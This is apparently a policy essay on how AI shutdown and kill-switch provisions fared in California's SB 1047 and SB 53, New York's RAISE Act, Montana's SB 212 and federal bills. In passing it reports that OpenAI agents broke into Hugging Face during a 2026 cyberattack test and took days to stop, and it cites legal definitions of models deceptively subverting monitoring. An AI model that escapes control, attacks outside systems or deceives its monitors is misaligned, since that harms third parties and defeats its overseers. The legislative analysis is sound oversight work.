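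The report's main criticism is that outsiders know too little about what happens inside AI companies, and most of its recommendations are meant to change that. It recommends that developers publish information about their safety practices and pre-release testing, and that independent evaluators check those claims. The law should protect these evaluators, as well as employees who report dangers. The report also recommends a system for collecting accounts of harm after release, to which companies would have to contribute and users could do so voluntarily.

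None of the report's eight principles concerns shutdown, and its table of contents lists no section on it. This is weak evidence of opposition to a shutdown duty, because the report expressly declines to argue for or against any particular bill. The group did take the underlying danger seriously, and a California State Senate press release quotes its finding that evidence for "loss of control concerns" had grown even since the March draft. One principle also leaves room for stronger measures later, suggesting that incident reports could reveal where regulators need new powers.

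### SB 53 before it was a safety bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, five months before the final report. According to FastDemocracy, a bill tracker, the Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May. Its title at the time was "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". CalCompute was a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener had not yet added safety rules for frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, so the unanimous vote does not show that senators supported such rules.

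In early July, Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 to require large developers to publish a safety and security protocol describing how they would respond to a serious incident. The amendment did not require them to be able to shut anything down. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that experts' emphasis on transparency had perhaps given him the go-ahead.

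### The shutdown disclosure of July 2025

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard SB 53 on 16 July, and Wiener agreed to many amendments. One would have required a developer to state in its protocol whether it could carry out a full shutdown in a critical incident. A developer could have complied by stating that it could not, and the committee's analysis stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the bill "does not mandate the ability to perform a full shutdown".

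Bennett's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (2025) describes the amendment, which concerned whether the developer could "promptly shut down copies of foundation models owned and controlled by" it. The committee limited it to these copies because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. The wording was slightly narrower than SB 1047's, which referred only to control. A company running a licensed model would control that copy without owning it.

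The clause would still have had some force. The bill prohibited materially false statements about how a developer managed catastrophic risk, so a company that knowingly published a false yes would have faced a penalty. The July amendments set the penalty at up to $1 million for a first knowing violation that created a material risk of death or catastrophe, and up to $10 million for later ones. From 2030, an outside auditor would also have checked each year whether the company was following its protocol. If a company published a no, hospitals and insurers could have considered that before relying on the model.

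LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that legislators amended the bill on 17 July and again on 2 and 5 September. By 5 September, they had removed the shutdown disclosure and most of the detail around it. The July text would have required developers to disclose who they would notify, how fast, and whether they could shut their models down. Under the September text, they only had to describe their approach to "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents".

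The changes were large enough for the Assembly to send the bill back to the privacy committee. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, opened the hearing on 11 September by saying that members had substantially amended the bill on the Assembly floor since July, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

California's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns, including dropping the audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The shutdown disclosure is not on the list. The closest item is "simplifying disclosure requirements", so the clause was probably cut as part of a general trimming. The list does not show whether any opponent objected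 to it specifically.

### What the signed law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a frontier AI framework, the new name for the safety protocol, covering ten subjects. The subjects include how the company sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around its oversight, but they do not include shutdown.

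A company must also publish a short report when it releases a model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months.

SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework. Bauer-Kahan described the idea in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), saying that companies would define their own protocols, make them public and "then they will have to follow them". If a company promised in its framework to take a model offline within four hours of confirming a certain kind of incident, failing to do so would be a violation. SB 53 therefore makes a shutdown commitment enforceable if a developer chooses to make one.

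The developer still decides what to commit to, though. Instead of promising a shutdown, it could write that it will respond "as appropriate", which commits it to very little. It can also withdraw a commitment, because the law lets a developer change its framework and gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company that found a shutdown promise inconvenient during an incident could try to rewrite the promise and justify the change afterward. A court might reject that, but the statute doesn't clearly rule it out.

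### When a loss of control has to be reported

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law does not give the Office the power to order a shutdown when it receives a report.

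The law does not define loss of control, and counts it as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July text had also included loss of control that damaged property. It also made any unauthorised access to model weights reportable, while the signed law covers only access that results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose weights have been stolen may therefore not have to report the theft under that provision, even though it can no longer shut down every copy of its model.

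A developer must also report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a kind it specifies.

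OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was not a reportable loss of control under the signed law, because nobody died or was hurt. Under the July 2025 text it probably would have been, since that draft counted damage to intangible property and cleaning up compromised servers costs money. OpenAI might still have had to report the breach as deception under the signed law, because the test was meant to measure skill at cyberattacks and not to provoke agents into deceiving OpenAI. The company would have had to decide for itself whether that was so, and whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

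The deadline would have made little difference in that case, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach within two days of its first alert. The rule matters more for a company that would rather say nothing, which can use the narrow definitions as an excuse.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, and both chambers passed it that June. The bill took a good deal from SB 1047. A large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, put "appropriate safeguards" in place before release, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither the original bill nor the version that passed required a shutdown capability, so, as with California's SB 53, there was no such requirement for legislators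 to remove.

The RAISE Act as passed came closer to requiring a shutdown capability than SB 53 did. The attorney general could have argued that, for a model able to run for days with access to other people's systems, no set of safeguards was appropriate without a way to stop it. The developer would have replied that legislators could have copied the shutdown clause from SB 1047 and had not. A court might well have found that reply persuasive.

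The passed text also defined an incident more broadly, covering a model acting without a user's request and the theft or escape of model weights. Such an event counted if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Under that wording, OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable.

In its analyses, the California committee says the RAISE Act requires independent audits, which in July 2025 it called arguably the most significant difference from SB 53. But its footnote links to print A of the bill, and the legislature passed print B, which had dropped the audits. Comparisons of the two laws that rely on print A can therefore wrongly attribute an audit requirement to the RAISE Act.

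MultiState (2025) described the RAISE Act in October as similar to the final SB 53 and noted that Hochul could still ask for amendments. She did, and the deal she announced in December replaced much of the text with language based on SB 53, removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that New York had finalised the Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

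TechCrunch's report on the bill's passage in June 2025 presented the missing kill switch as an advantage, an example of how the drafters had answered criticism of earlier AI safety bills. This was the reporter's description, not a quotation from Bores or Gounardes. It shows that people following the bill noticed the difference and thought it would help, but not that either sponsor left the duty out for that reason.

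### The bills side by side

The RAISE Act appears twice in the table because the governor's amendments changed it so much.

| | SB 1047, enrolled 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE, passed June 2025 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability duty | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Published plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
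| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The later laws left out more than the shutdown duty. SB 53 also lacks the ban on risky releases and the audit, even though the working group had recommended independent assessment. Legislators kept the disclosure requirements and left out most of the other duties. A drafter who attributes the missing shutdown duty to a defect specific to shutdown also has to explain why legislators dropped the audit.

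The penalties in SB 1047 and SB 53 are hard to compare because they apply in different circumstances. SB 1047's were much larger, at $100 million for a first violation if the training computation cost $1 billion, but they applied only when a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. SB 53's penalty is $1 million, less than eight minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $70 billion a year, but it applies to a late report or a broken promise even if no harm follows.

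### The case for disclosure

Requiring disclosure makes sense when legislators do not yet know what else to require. SB 1047 left "promptly" undefined and prescribed no test, partly because there was no established practice to draw on. If companies have to publish their plans, legislators can compare them and later require everyone to match the best. The committee's September analysis reproduces a letter in which Anthropic praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The letter does not mention the shutdown duty, but it was one of the most prescriptive requirements in SB 1047.

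Published information also helps people outside government. Most of what anyone knows about how hard it was to stop OpenAI's agents in July 2026 comes from OpenAI's own technical report. California's November 2026 proposal to require shutdown plans draws on incidents that became public through such reports. OpenAI published much of this voluntarily, but a law that made such accounts routine would give the next legislature better evidence than legislators had when they wrote SB 1047.

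Supporters can add that SB 53 is in force, while SB 1047's stronger capability duty never took effect. On their view, a disclosure law that a governor will sign does more good than a shutdown duty that he vetoes, at least until the politics change. This argument has merit, but it assumes that the shutdown duty was what made SB 1047 unacceptable, and Newsom's veto message does not mention that duty.

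### What disclosure leaves undone

The working group wanted outside assessment as well as disclosure by developers because, it wrote, the value of transparency "is naturally limited by the information these developers have". If SB 53 had kept its July clause and OpenAI had been asked in June 2026 whether it could promptly shut down the models it owned and controlled, it could have said yes in good faith. A month later, it needed nine days to finish shutting down the family of models behind the breach.

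Publishing a plan does not give a company the ability to stop its model, even if the company candidly admits that it can't. When harm grows by the hour, a report two weeks later is useful mainly to investigators.

Disclosure can push companies to build a shutdown capability if customers or investors penalize those without one. This might work when a hospital is choosing between two suppliers, but it would do less for bystanders such as Hugging Face. SB 53 as signed also does not require companies to disclose whether they have this capability, which customers would need to know to compare suppliers.

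Anthropic's position has moved. In June 2026, nine months after the letter praising disclosure, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes his essay at length. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted regulators to be able to block or reverse a release. Reversing a release means withdrawing a model that people are already using, so the developer would need a way to turn it off.

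If nobody tests the shutdown capability, a company can satisfy a duty to have one with a document, much as it would satisfy a disclosure rule. Still, under SB 1047's duty, unlike the July clause, a company without any means of shutdown would have been breaking the law, and a judge could have made it build one. That advantage is worth having for models that act on their own. For a model that only answers questions, and whose developer can simply stop serving it, an honest public statement might achieve nearly as much at far less cost.

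### The auditing laws of 2026

California's 2026 auditing laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, bring back the independent checks that SB 53 lost, and SB 813 creates a commission to write the auditors' standards. Neither law is a shutdown mandate. The committee's analysis of the mid-2026 version of SB 813 lists no shutdown duty and notes that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. Under the bill, a company is not liable merely for failing to meet one of the commission's standards.

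The commission's standards could still lead auditors to check for a shutdown capability. The commission must write two kinds, minimum compliance standards and advanced safety standards. Under a minimum compliance standard, auditors check whether a system meets existing state law. SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown capability, so they would have none to test in a frontier model unless the developer had promised one in its framework. Under an advanced safety standard, they must assess whether a company's measures to "prevent, mitigate, and respond to" foreseeable risks are adequate. The commission could reasonably decide that an adequate response to a runaway agent includes being able to stop it, and ask to see a drill, but this would apply only to companies that sought the advanced assessment.

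The commission does not have to exist until 1 July 2027, so a useful shutdown standard is unlikely before 2028. One of the commission's seven members must come from an AI business with more than 100 workers and another from a smaller one. Illinois also took up auditing in 2026, in SB 315. There too, a compliance audit covers shutdown only if the statute or the developer's own plan contains a shutdown commitment.

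A legislature that is not ready to require developers to be able to shut down their models could get much of the benefit by restoring the July clause in a stronger form. The clause could require a developer to report the date of its last shutdown drill, how long it took to stop the last copy, and the name of the outside observer. Those details would be harder to provide without having run a drill than a simple "yes" to whether it can shut down its models.

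## Working out why a shutdown clause was dropped

Someone who compares SB 1047 with SB 53 could easily conclude that California's legislators tried a shutdown duty, found it unworkable and gave it up. In fact Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for other stated reasons, and Wiener never put the duty in SB 53. People make this mistake when they compare two finished texts and guess at the reason for the difference. A more reliable method has five steps:

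1. Collect every version of the bill, including amendments that a committee adopted along the way.
2. Find the two consecutive versions between which the clause changed, and date the change.
3. Name the kind of event, such as a narrowing, a removal, an omission from a later bill, a veto of the whole bill, an objection by one member or a lack of time.
4. List the objections people made before that date, and look for something that connects one of them to the change.
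5. Look for another case that contradicts the explanation.

How the clause was dropped determines whose reasons to look for. If a committee narrowed the clause, the best source is usually the committee's staff analysis. If the governor vetoed the bill, the best source is the veto message. A sponsor who amends their own bill may leave no written reason. If the bill ran out of time, there may be no decision to explain.

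Dates can rule out an explanation but cannot prove one. An objection first raised in March cannot explain an amendment made in February. One raised in January might explain it, but the sponsor may never have heard it. The evidence is strongest when the people who made the change name the objection themselves. In its June 2024 analysis of SB 1047, for example, California's Assembly privacy committee discussed the fear of a kill switch inside open-source models and limited the shutdown duty to models that developers control.

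### Montana's shutdown duty

On 24 January 2025, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, introduced SB 212, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). Its main purpose was to restrain regulation. Under the bill, any government restriction on the private use of computing had to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, the hardest test for a law to pass in American courts. But the bill also contained a shutdown mandate for critical infrastructure, which in Montana law covers 22 kinds of facility, including power plants, dams and oil refineries.

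An organisation using an AI system to control such a facility, even partly, had to be able to disable that control and return the facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Anyone carrying out a "full shutdown" also had to consider, "as appropriate", disruptions to critical infrastructure. The sentence on full shutdowns was very similar to one in SB 1047, and SB 212 never defined the term, so the drafter may well have borrowed it from California.

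The enrolled bill from the Montana Legislature is much weaker.

| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system that controls a critical facility, wholly or partly | Only a "critical" AI system, one that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in it |
| Ability to disable the AI | Required | Not required |
| Plan for running the facility without the AI | Required | Not required |
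| Review and testing | Annual review, plus testing | Not required |
| Risk management policy | Required | Required, but only after the system is in use |

The shutdown requirement therefore did not survive. The operator's policy must be reasonable, and the operator must consider a recognised framework when writing it, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That framework recommends having a way to deactivate an AI system that performs badly, so an operator who uses it has to think about shutdown. But the operator can decide against it or choose a different framework.

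The new definition also fits infrastructure poorly. Its wording closely resembles that of Colorado's 2024 AI law, which concerns decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Montana's law does not define "consequential decision", as Colorado's does, so an operator could dispute whether opening a dam's gates counts as one.

The amendment also removed shutdown from a second place. The introduced bill gave examples of interests compelling enough to justify restricting computing, and one was ensuring that AI-controlled infrastructure could be shut down. The enacted list mentions a risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, but a city or state agency that wanted a shutdown rule would now have to prove that its interest was compelling without being able to cite the list.

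Several published accounts suggest that the shutdown duty survived. westernmt.news' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* reported after the signing that the law included "a shutdown mechanism and compulsory annual risk management reviews". Nine months later, *2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025) still summarised the signed act as "requiring shutdowns". Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)* (2025) stops at the bill's introduction and lists it as under deliberation. These accounts probably all rely on the introduced version, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The summary in *2025 Capitol Tracker* would have been wrong even in January, because the bill required the ability to disable the AI but did not require anyone to use it.

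Amended drafts can mislead a careful reader too. Legislatures strike through deleted words, and the strikethrough disappears when the text is copied into a plain file. In a plain copy of the committee's version from the Montana Legislature, the old and new titles run together as "requiring shutdown capabilities a risk management policy", so the deleted duty appears to still be in the bill. An ungrammatical sentence is a good sign of this problem. A reader can confirm the final wording in the enrolled bill or in the codified law, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), which contains only the policy requirement.

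A Senate committee heard the bill on 30 January and approved an amended version, without the shutdown duty, on 25 February. The Senate then passed the bill 50 to 0 and the House passed it 61 to 38. Because the duty had already been removed, neither vote is evidence of what members thought about shutdown.

The cause is harder to find because the Montana Legislature's copy of the amendment names Zolnikov as the requester but gives no reason. Around the time of the Senate vote, he said in the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana* that the state should "start restricting in a narrow, detailed way". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that after the signing he complained that other states' approach was "unfair to business". Both remarks appeared after the committee had acted, and neither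 was about the shutdown duty.

One clue is that the amendment lets a plan prepared under federal requirements satisfy the state's rule. This suggests that someone, perhaps a utility that already answers to federal regulators, was worried about duplicate obligations. The next place to look is the testimony from the January hearing. Until someone finds a stated reason, we can say only that the sponsor had his own clause removed in committee for reasons he did not give.

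### One objection in the Senate

Kennedy told the Senate on 16 September 2026, in about a sentence, that his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. If the bill's text matches that description, it would not cover a model that nobody sells, such as OpenAI's escaped prototype. Anews reports that he was thinking of AI that improves itself until people can no longer control it, which could well happen in a laboratory before any sale.

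A Senate bill normally needs floor time, which the majority leader controls, and 60 votes to end debate if opponents want to keep talking. A senator can try to avoid both by asking for unanimous consent. The request succeeds without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. A single objection leaves the bill where it was, and the objector doesn't have to give a reason.

Kennedy chose this route because he thought an AI bill could not pass in the ordinary way. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, quote him as saying that such a bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably in the lame-duck session too. He thought only his own idea could be done soon, and he was unsure whether anyone would object. The New York Sun, in *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’*, was already reporting resistance from both parties.

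Besides asking about doctors' prescription software, Rand Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines. He wanted Congress to understand the technology first and proposed a study committee, which Kennedy turned down. According to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, Kennedy conceded that his bill was imperfect but said his colleagues would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts".

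This is unusually direct evidence, because Paul explained why he was stopping the bill as he did it. But it explains only one senator's position. The other senators did not have to take one, and some who disliked the bill may have been happy to let Paul object. Kennedy could test Paul's stated reason by offering a version limited to the largest developers, as the House bill is, which would mostly remove the worry about doctors. If Paul objected again, breadth was probably not his main concern.

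Other AI bills were also stuck. Stanciuc counted three rival Senate proposals that week, none with a timetable for a vote. The House had only a few days left before its election break, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and Speaker Mike Johnson had said AI legislation could not be rushed. Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers divided within both parties.

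The most promising Senate talks were between Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

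Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If Kennedy's bill is among them, a later researcher should record that one senator blocked a shortcut and the bill then ran out of time, not that the Senate rejected a kill switch.

### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

Senators Joe Lieberman (independent), Susan Collins (Republican) and Tom Carper (Democrat) introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act on 10 June 2010. The bill dealt with computer networks in general, but people remember it for its emergency power. According to a notice from the privacy group EPIC, *New Cybersecurity Legislation Introduced* (2010), the president could have declared a "national cyber emergency" and ordered emergency measures. These could not override the federal laws that limit wiretapping and surveillance.

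SC Magazine reported that the power covered public and private critical infrastructure and applied to imminent threats as well as ongoing attacks. The president could therefore have acted on a warning, which the House's AI Kill Switch Act does not allow.

Critics called this an "internet kill switch". The term exaggerated the bill, which concerned critical infrastructure, not the whole internet, but the worry had some basis. CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, feared the emergency powers included authority to "shut down or limit Internet traffic on private systems". An earlier bill from Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe would have let the government order certain networks or websites disconnected. Dark Reading's *Senate Bill Proposes Office Of Cyberspace Policy*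 notes that this power had already been removed from that bill, so critics had reason to think it was returning under other sponsors.

Much of the opposition concerned who would hold the power. Suderman, in *Internet kill switch?*, summed up Lieberman's solution as "Put the president in charge." The sponsors replied that their bill would be narrower than the Communications Act of 1934, which already let a president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. Lieu and Moran made a similar argument in 2026, when they complained that the Commerce Department had to use export law against Anthropic.

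The "kill switch" label clearly took up the sponsors' time. The day before the committee vote, Lieberman and Collins published a rebuttal, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010). Federal News Network's *Cybersecurity bill clears Senate hurdle* describes supporters still disputing reports about a kill switch at the vote.

The criticism probably changed the text too. EPIC's *Cybersecurity Legislation Moves Forward in Congress* (2010) records that on 24 June the committee limited the president's power to declare an emergency and defined more precisely which infrastructure the bill covered. Both changes addressed the criticism and came two weeks after it began. The committee then approved the bill unanimously.

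It is harder to say that the label killed the bill. The committee did not formally report its new text until 15 December, according to the U.S. Senate's *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010). The Congress ended 19 days later, which was too little time to pass a bill of nearly 200 pages that had not had a floor vote in either chamber. The controversy may have made Senate leaders reluctant to schedule the bill earlier, but the dates alone are not enough to establish that.

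In February 2011 the same senators introduced a new version, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act, which stated that neither the president nor any other official could shut down the internet. It did not pass either, which suggests that wording was not the only obstacle.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets these bills beside the Californian, New York and British ones.

| Bill | What happened to the shutdown provision | When | Stated or likely reason |
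|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberman-Collins bill | A committee limited the emergency power | June 2010 | Probably criticism of presidential power |
| | The bill lapsed | January 2011 | None stated |
| SB 1047 | The Assembly narrowed the duty | June 2024 | Developers cannot stop copies they do not control |
| | Newsom vetoed the whole bill | September 2024 | How the bill chose which models to cover |
| Montana SB 212 | The sponsor had the duty removed in committee | February 2025 | None stated |
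| SB 53 | The bill never contained the duty, and legislators cut a disclosure about shutdown | By September 2025 | For the cut, probably simpler disclosure rules |
| RAISE Act | The bill never contained the duty | 2025 | None stated by the sponsors |
| British new clause | Parliament did not adopt it, and the government rejected a similar amendment | June and September 2026 | Britain cannot turn off AI elsewhere |
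| AI Emergency Button Act | One senator blocked fast passage | September 2026 | Too broad, and too little study |

These bills lost their shutdown provisions in different ways, so one explanation is unlikely to fit them all. Of the six common explanations, some can account for a change of wording and others for a bill that never reached a vote.

The best-documented reason for any change in the table is that developers cannot shut down downloaded copies of their models. The committee that narrowed SB 1047 gave this reason itself, and a year later it limited SB 53's disclosure clause for the same reason. The British government made a related argument about models running abroad.

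But this difficulty doesn't explain why a legislature would delete a shutdown duty rather than limit it to copies the developer controls, which would solve the problem. Montana is the clearest counterexample. Its duty concerned an operator's control over its own power plant or dam, so nobody had to find copies on other people's computers, yet the sponsor still removed it.

Industry lobbying and the cost of compliance may explain why a clause was dropped. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and the California committee said it had narrowed SB 53 to address opposition. Montana's amendment also fits this explanation because it removed the parts of the duty that would have cost the most, including testing and a plan for running a facility without AI.

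No company is known to have asked a legislature to remove a shutdown clause in particular. Meta's published complaint about SB 1047 covered the whole bill. Cost is also a poor explanation for why SB 53 lost its disclosure clause, because a developer could have complied by writing that it was unable to shut its models down. A developer might have feared embarrassment or liability for a false answer rather than the expense of complying.

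In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all agreed that AI development should slow down, WLRN reported, but Congress still did not act that year. Their agreement did not amount to support for any particular bill, though, and their lobbyists may have taken a different position.

**Distrust of government power** fits the 2010 case well. Critics attacked a presidential power, and the committee responded by limiting it. Kennedy seems to have expected the same attack, since he made a point of leaving control of the switch with the companies.

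His bill still failed at the first objection, which is a serious problem for the explanation. Paul objected to the burden on businesses and doctors, not to an official's power to order a shutdown. Neither SB 1047 as enrolled nor Montana's original duty gave any official a new power to order one. Removing that power from a bill answers one kind of opponent, but another kind may be just as effective.

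A broader dislike of regulation might explain why Montana dropped the clause, because a mandate on private computing fits awkwardly in a bill written to prevent such mandates. But Zolnikov's first draft dealt with that conflict by listing shutdown among the compelling interests, so in January he evidently thought the two were compatible.

The label "kill switch" hurt the sponsors in 2010, when opponents used it to describe switching off a network that nearly everyone relied on. By 2026 supporters had adopted it. Lieu and Moran put the phrase in the title of their bill, and Kennedy used it on the floor, although the phrase in his own title is "emergency button". They could expect voters to like the idea of switching off a machine that had escaped.

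Montana's SB 212 is evidence against the "kill switch" label as a general cause, because the bill's text never used the phrase and the shutdown clause was still removed. The claim that a bill would do better without a kill switch comes mostly from press coverage of the RAISE Act, and no sponsor has confirmed it. The label may have discouraged some drafters from proposing a shutdown duty at all, but that would be very hard to detect because there would be no amendment removing the clause.

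**Disclosure is easier to agree on.** SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law with disclosure duties but no duty to be able to shut a model down. In Montana, the sponsor replaced a required ability to act with a required written policy, which operators do not have to publish. Paul's study committee would have required even less of companies. This consistent pattern makes sense because people can agree that a company should write something down even when they disagree about what it should do.

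This explanation is incomplete because it describes what replaced the shutdown duty but not why legislators dropped it. It also doesn't fit the details of SB 53. If disclosure requirements were reliably easy to pass, the clause under which developers would disclose whether they could shut down their models should have survived, but legislators cut that too.

Two days before Kennedy's request, Trump dismissed the industry's calls for regulation and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Republican leaders have little reason to spend floor time on a bill their president might veto, and a decision to avoid one would not show up in any bill's text. Trump may have influenced the states earlier. Montana's duty disappeared in early 2025, and MultiState thought the change in federal policy under Trump had helped to slow state regulation in that period, along with fear of Chinese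 competition after the release of the DeepSeek model.

In both cases the only evidence is timing. Paul's reported objections did not rely on Trump, and Speaker Johnson had urged patience the day before Trump's post. Cruz blamed the standstill on the lack of agreement between the parties. Trump's opposition cannot explain the failure of SB 1047, which happened while Biden was president, or of the 2010 bill.

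Lack of time deserves more attention as an explanation. It helps explain why both the 2010 bill and Kennedy's stalled, and it could have stalled them even if nobody opposed a shutdown power. Congress passes few of the bills its members introduce, so a bill's failure often needs no special explanation. Lack of time cannot explain why Montana's bill lost its shutdown duty, because that bill passed in under three months.

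Someone drafting a new bill would need different fixes for different objections. Limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls addresses the first objection, and a revenue or computing threshold addresses Paul's question about doctors. Limits on who may order a shutdown, and for how long, address the criticisms made in 2010. None of these changes would help a bill that lacks floor time or the president's support.

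### Why the idea returned in 2026

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill "in light of" OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But the bill was drafted before the disclosure, so the breach cannot be why it was written.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reported that the sponsors also cited the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models. That episode began on 12 June, a month before the date on the draft, so it is the only one of the two events that could have prompted the drafting. The bill's power to issue orders also fits that episode well. This is an inference from dates, and the drafters may have started earlier.

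Changes in the technology had also made the idea more persuasive. When the Assembly debated SB 1047, most people knew AI as a chatbot, and a runaway system was a future possibility. By July 2026, agents could run code and make payments on their own. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists this change as part of the bill's background. Supporters could point to a company that had lost control of its agents and needed days to find and stop everything.

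The lack of a shutdown duty in earlier laws also left a gap for the House bill to fill. A supporter of the bill, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, said that "no law guarantees" that the largest developers can shut their systems down. If SB 1047 had taken effect or SB 53 had included the duty, companies in California would already have been subject to it, and the case for a federal bill would have rested mainly on the power to give orders.

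Pressure grew again in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Kennedy brought his bill to the floor soon afterwards.

By then shutdown was appearing in other bills too. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the order power in Kennedy's bill, this one is part of a larger system of audits and assessments. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would develop ways to find, track and control AI agents. The act would help companies keep the kind of inventory that a shutdown depends on.
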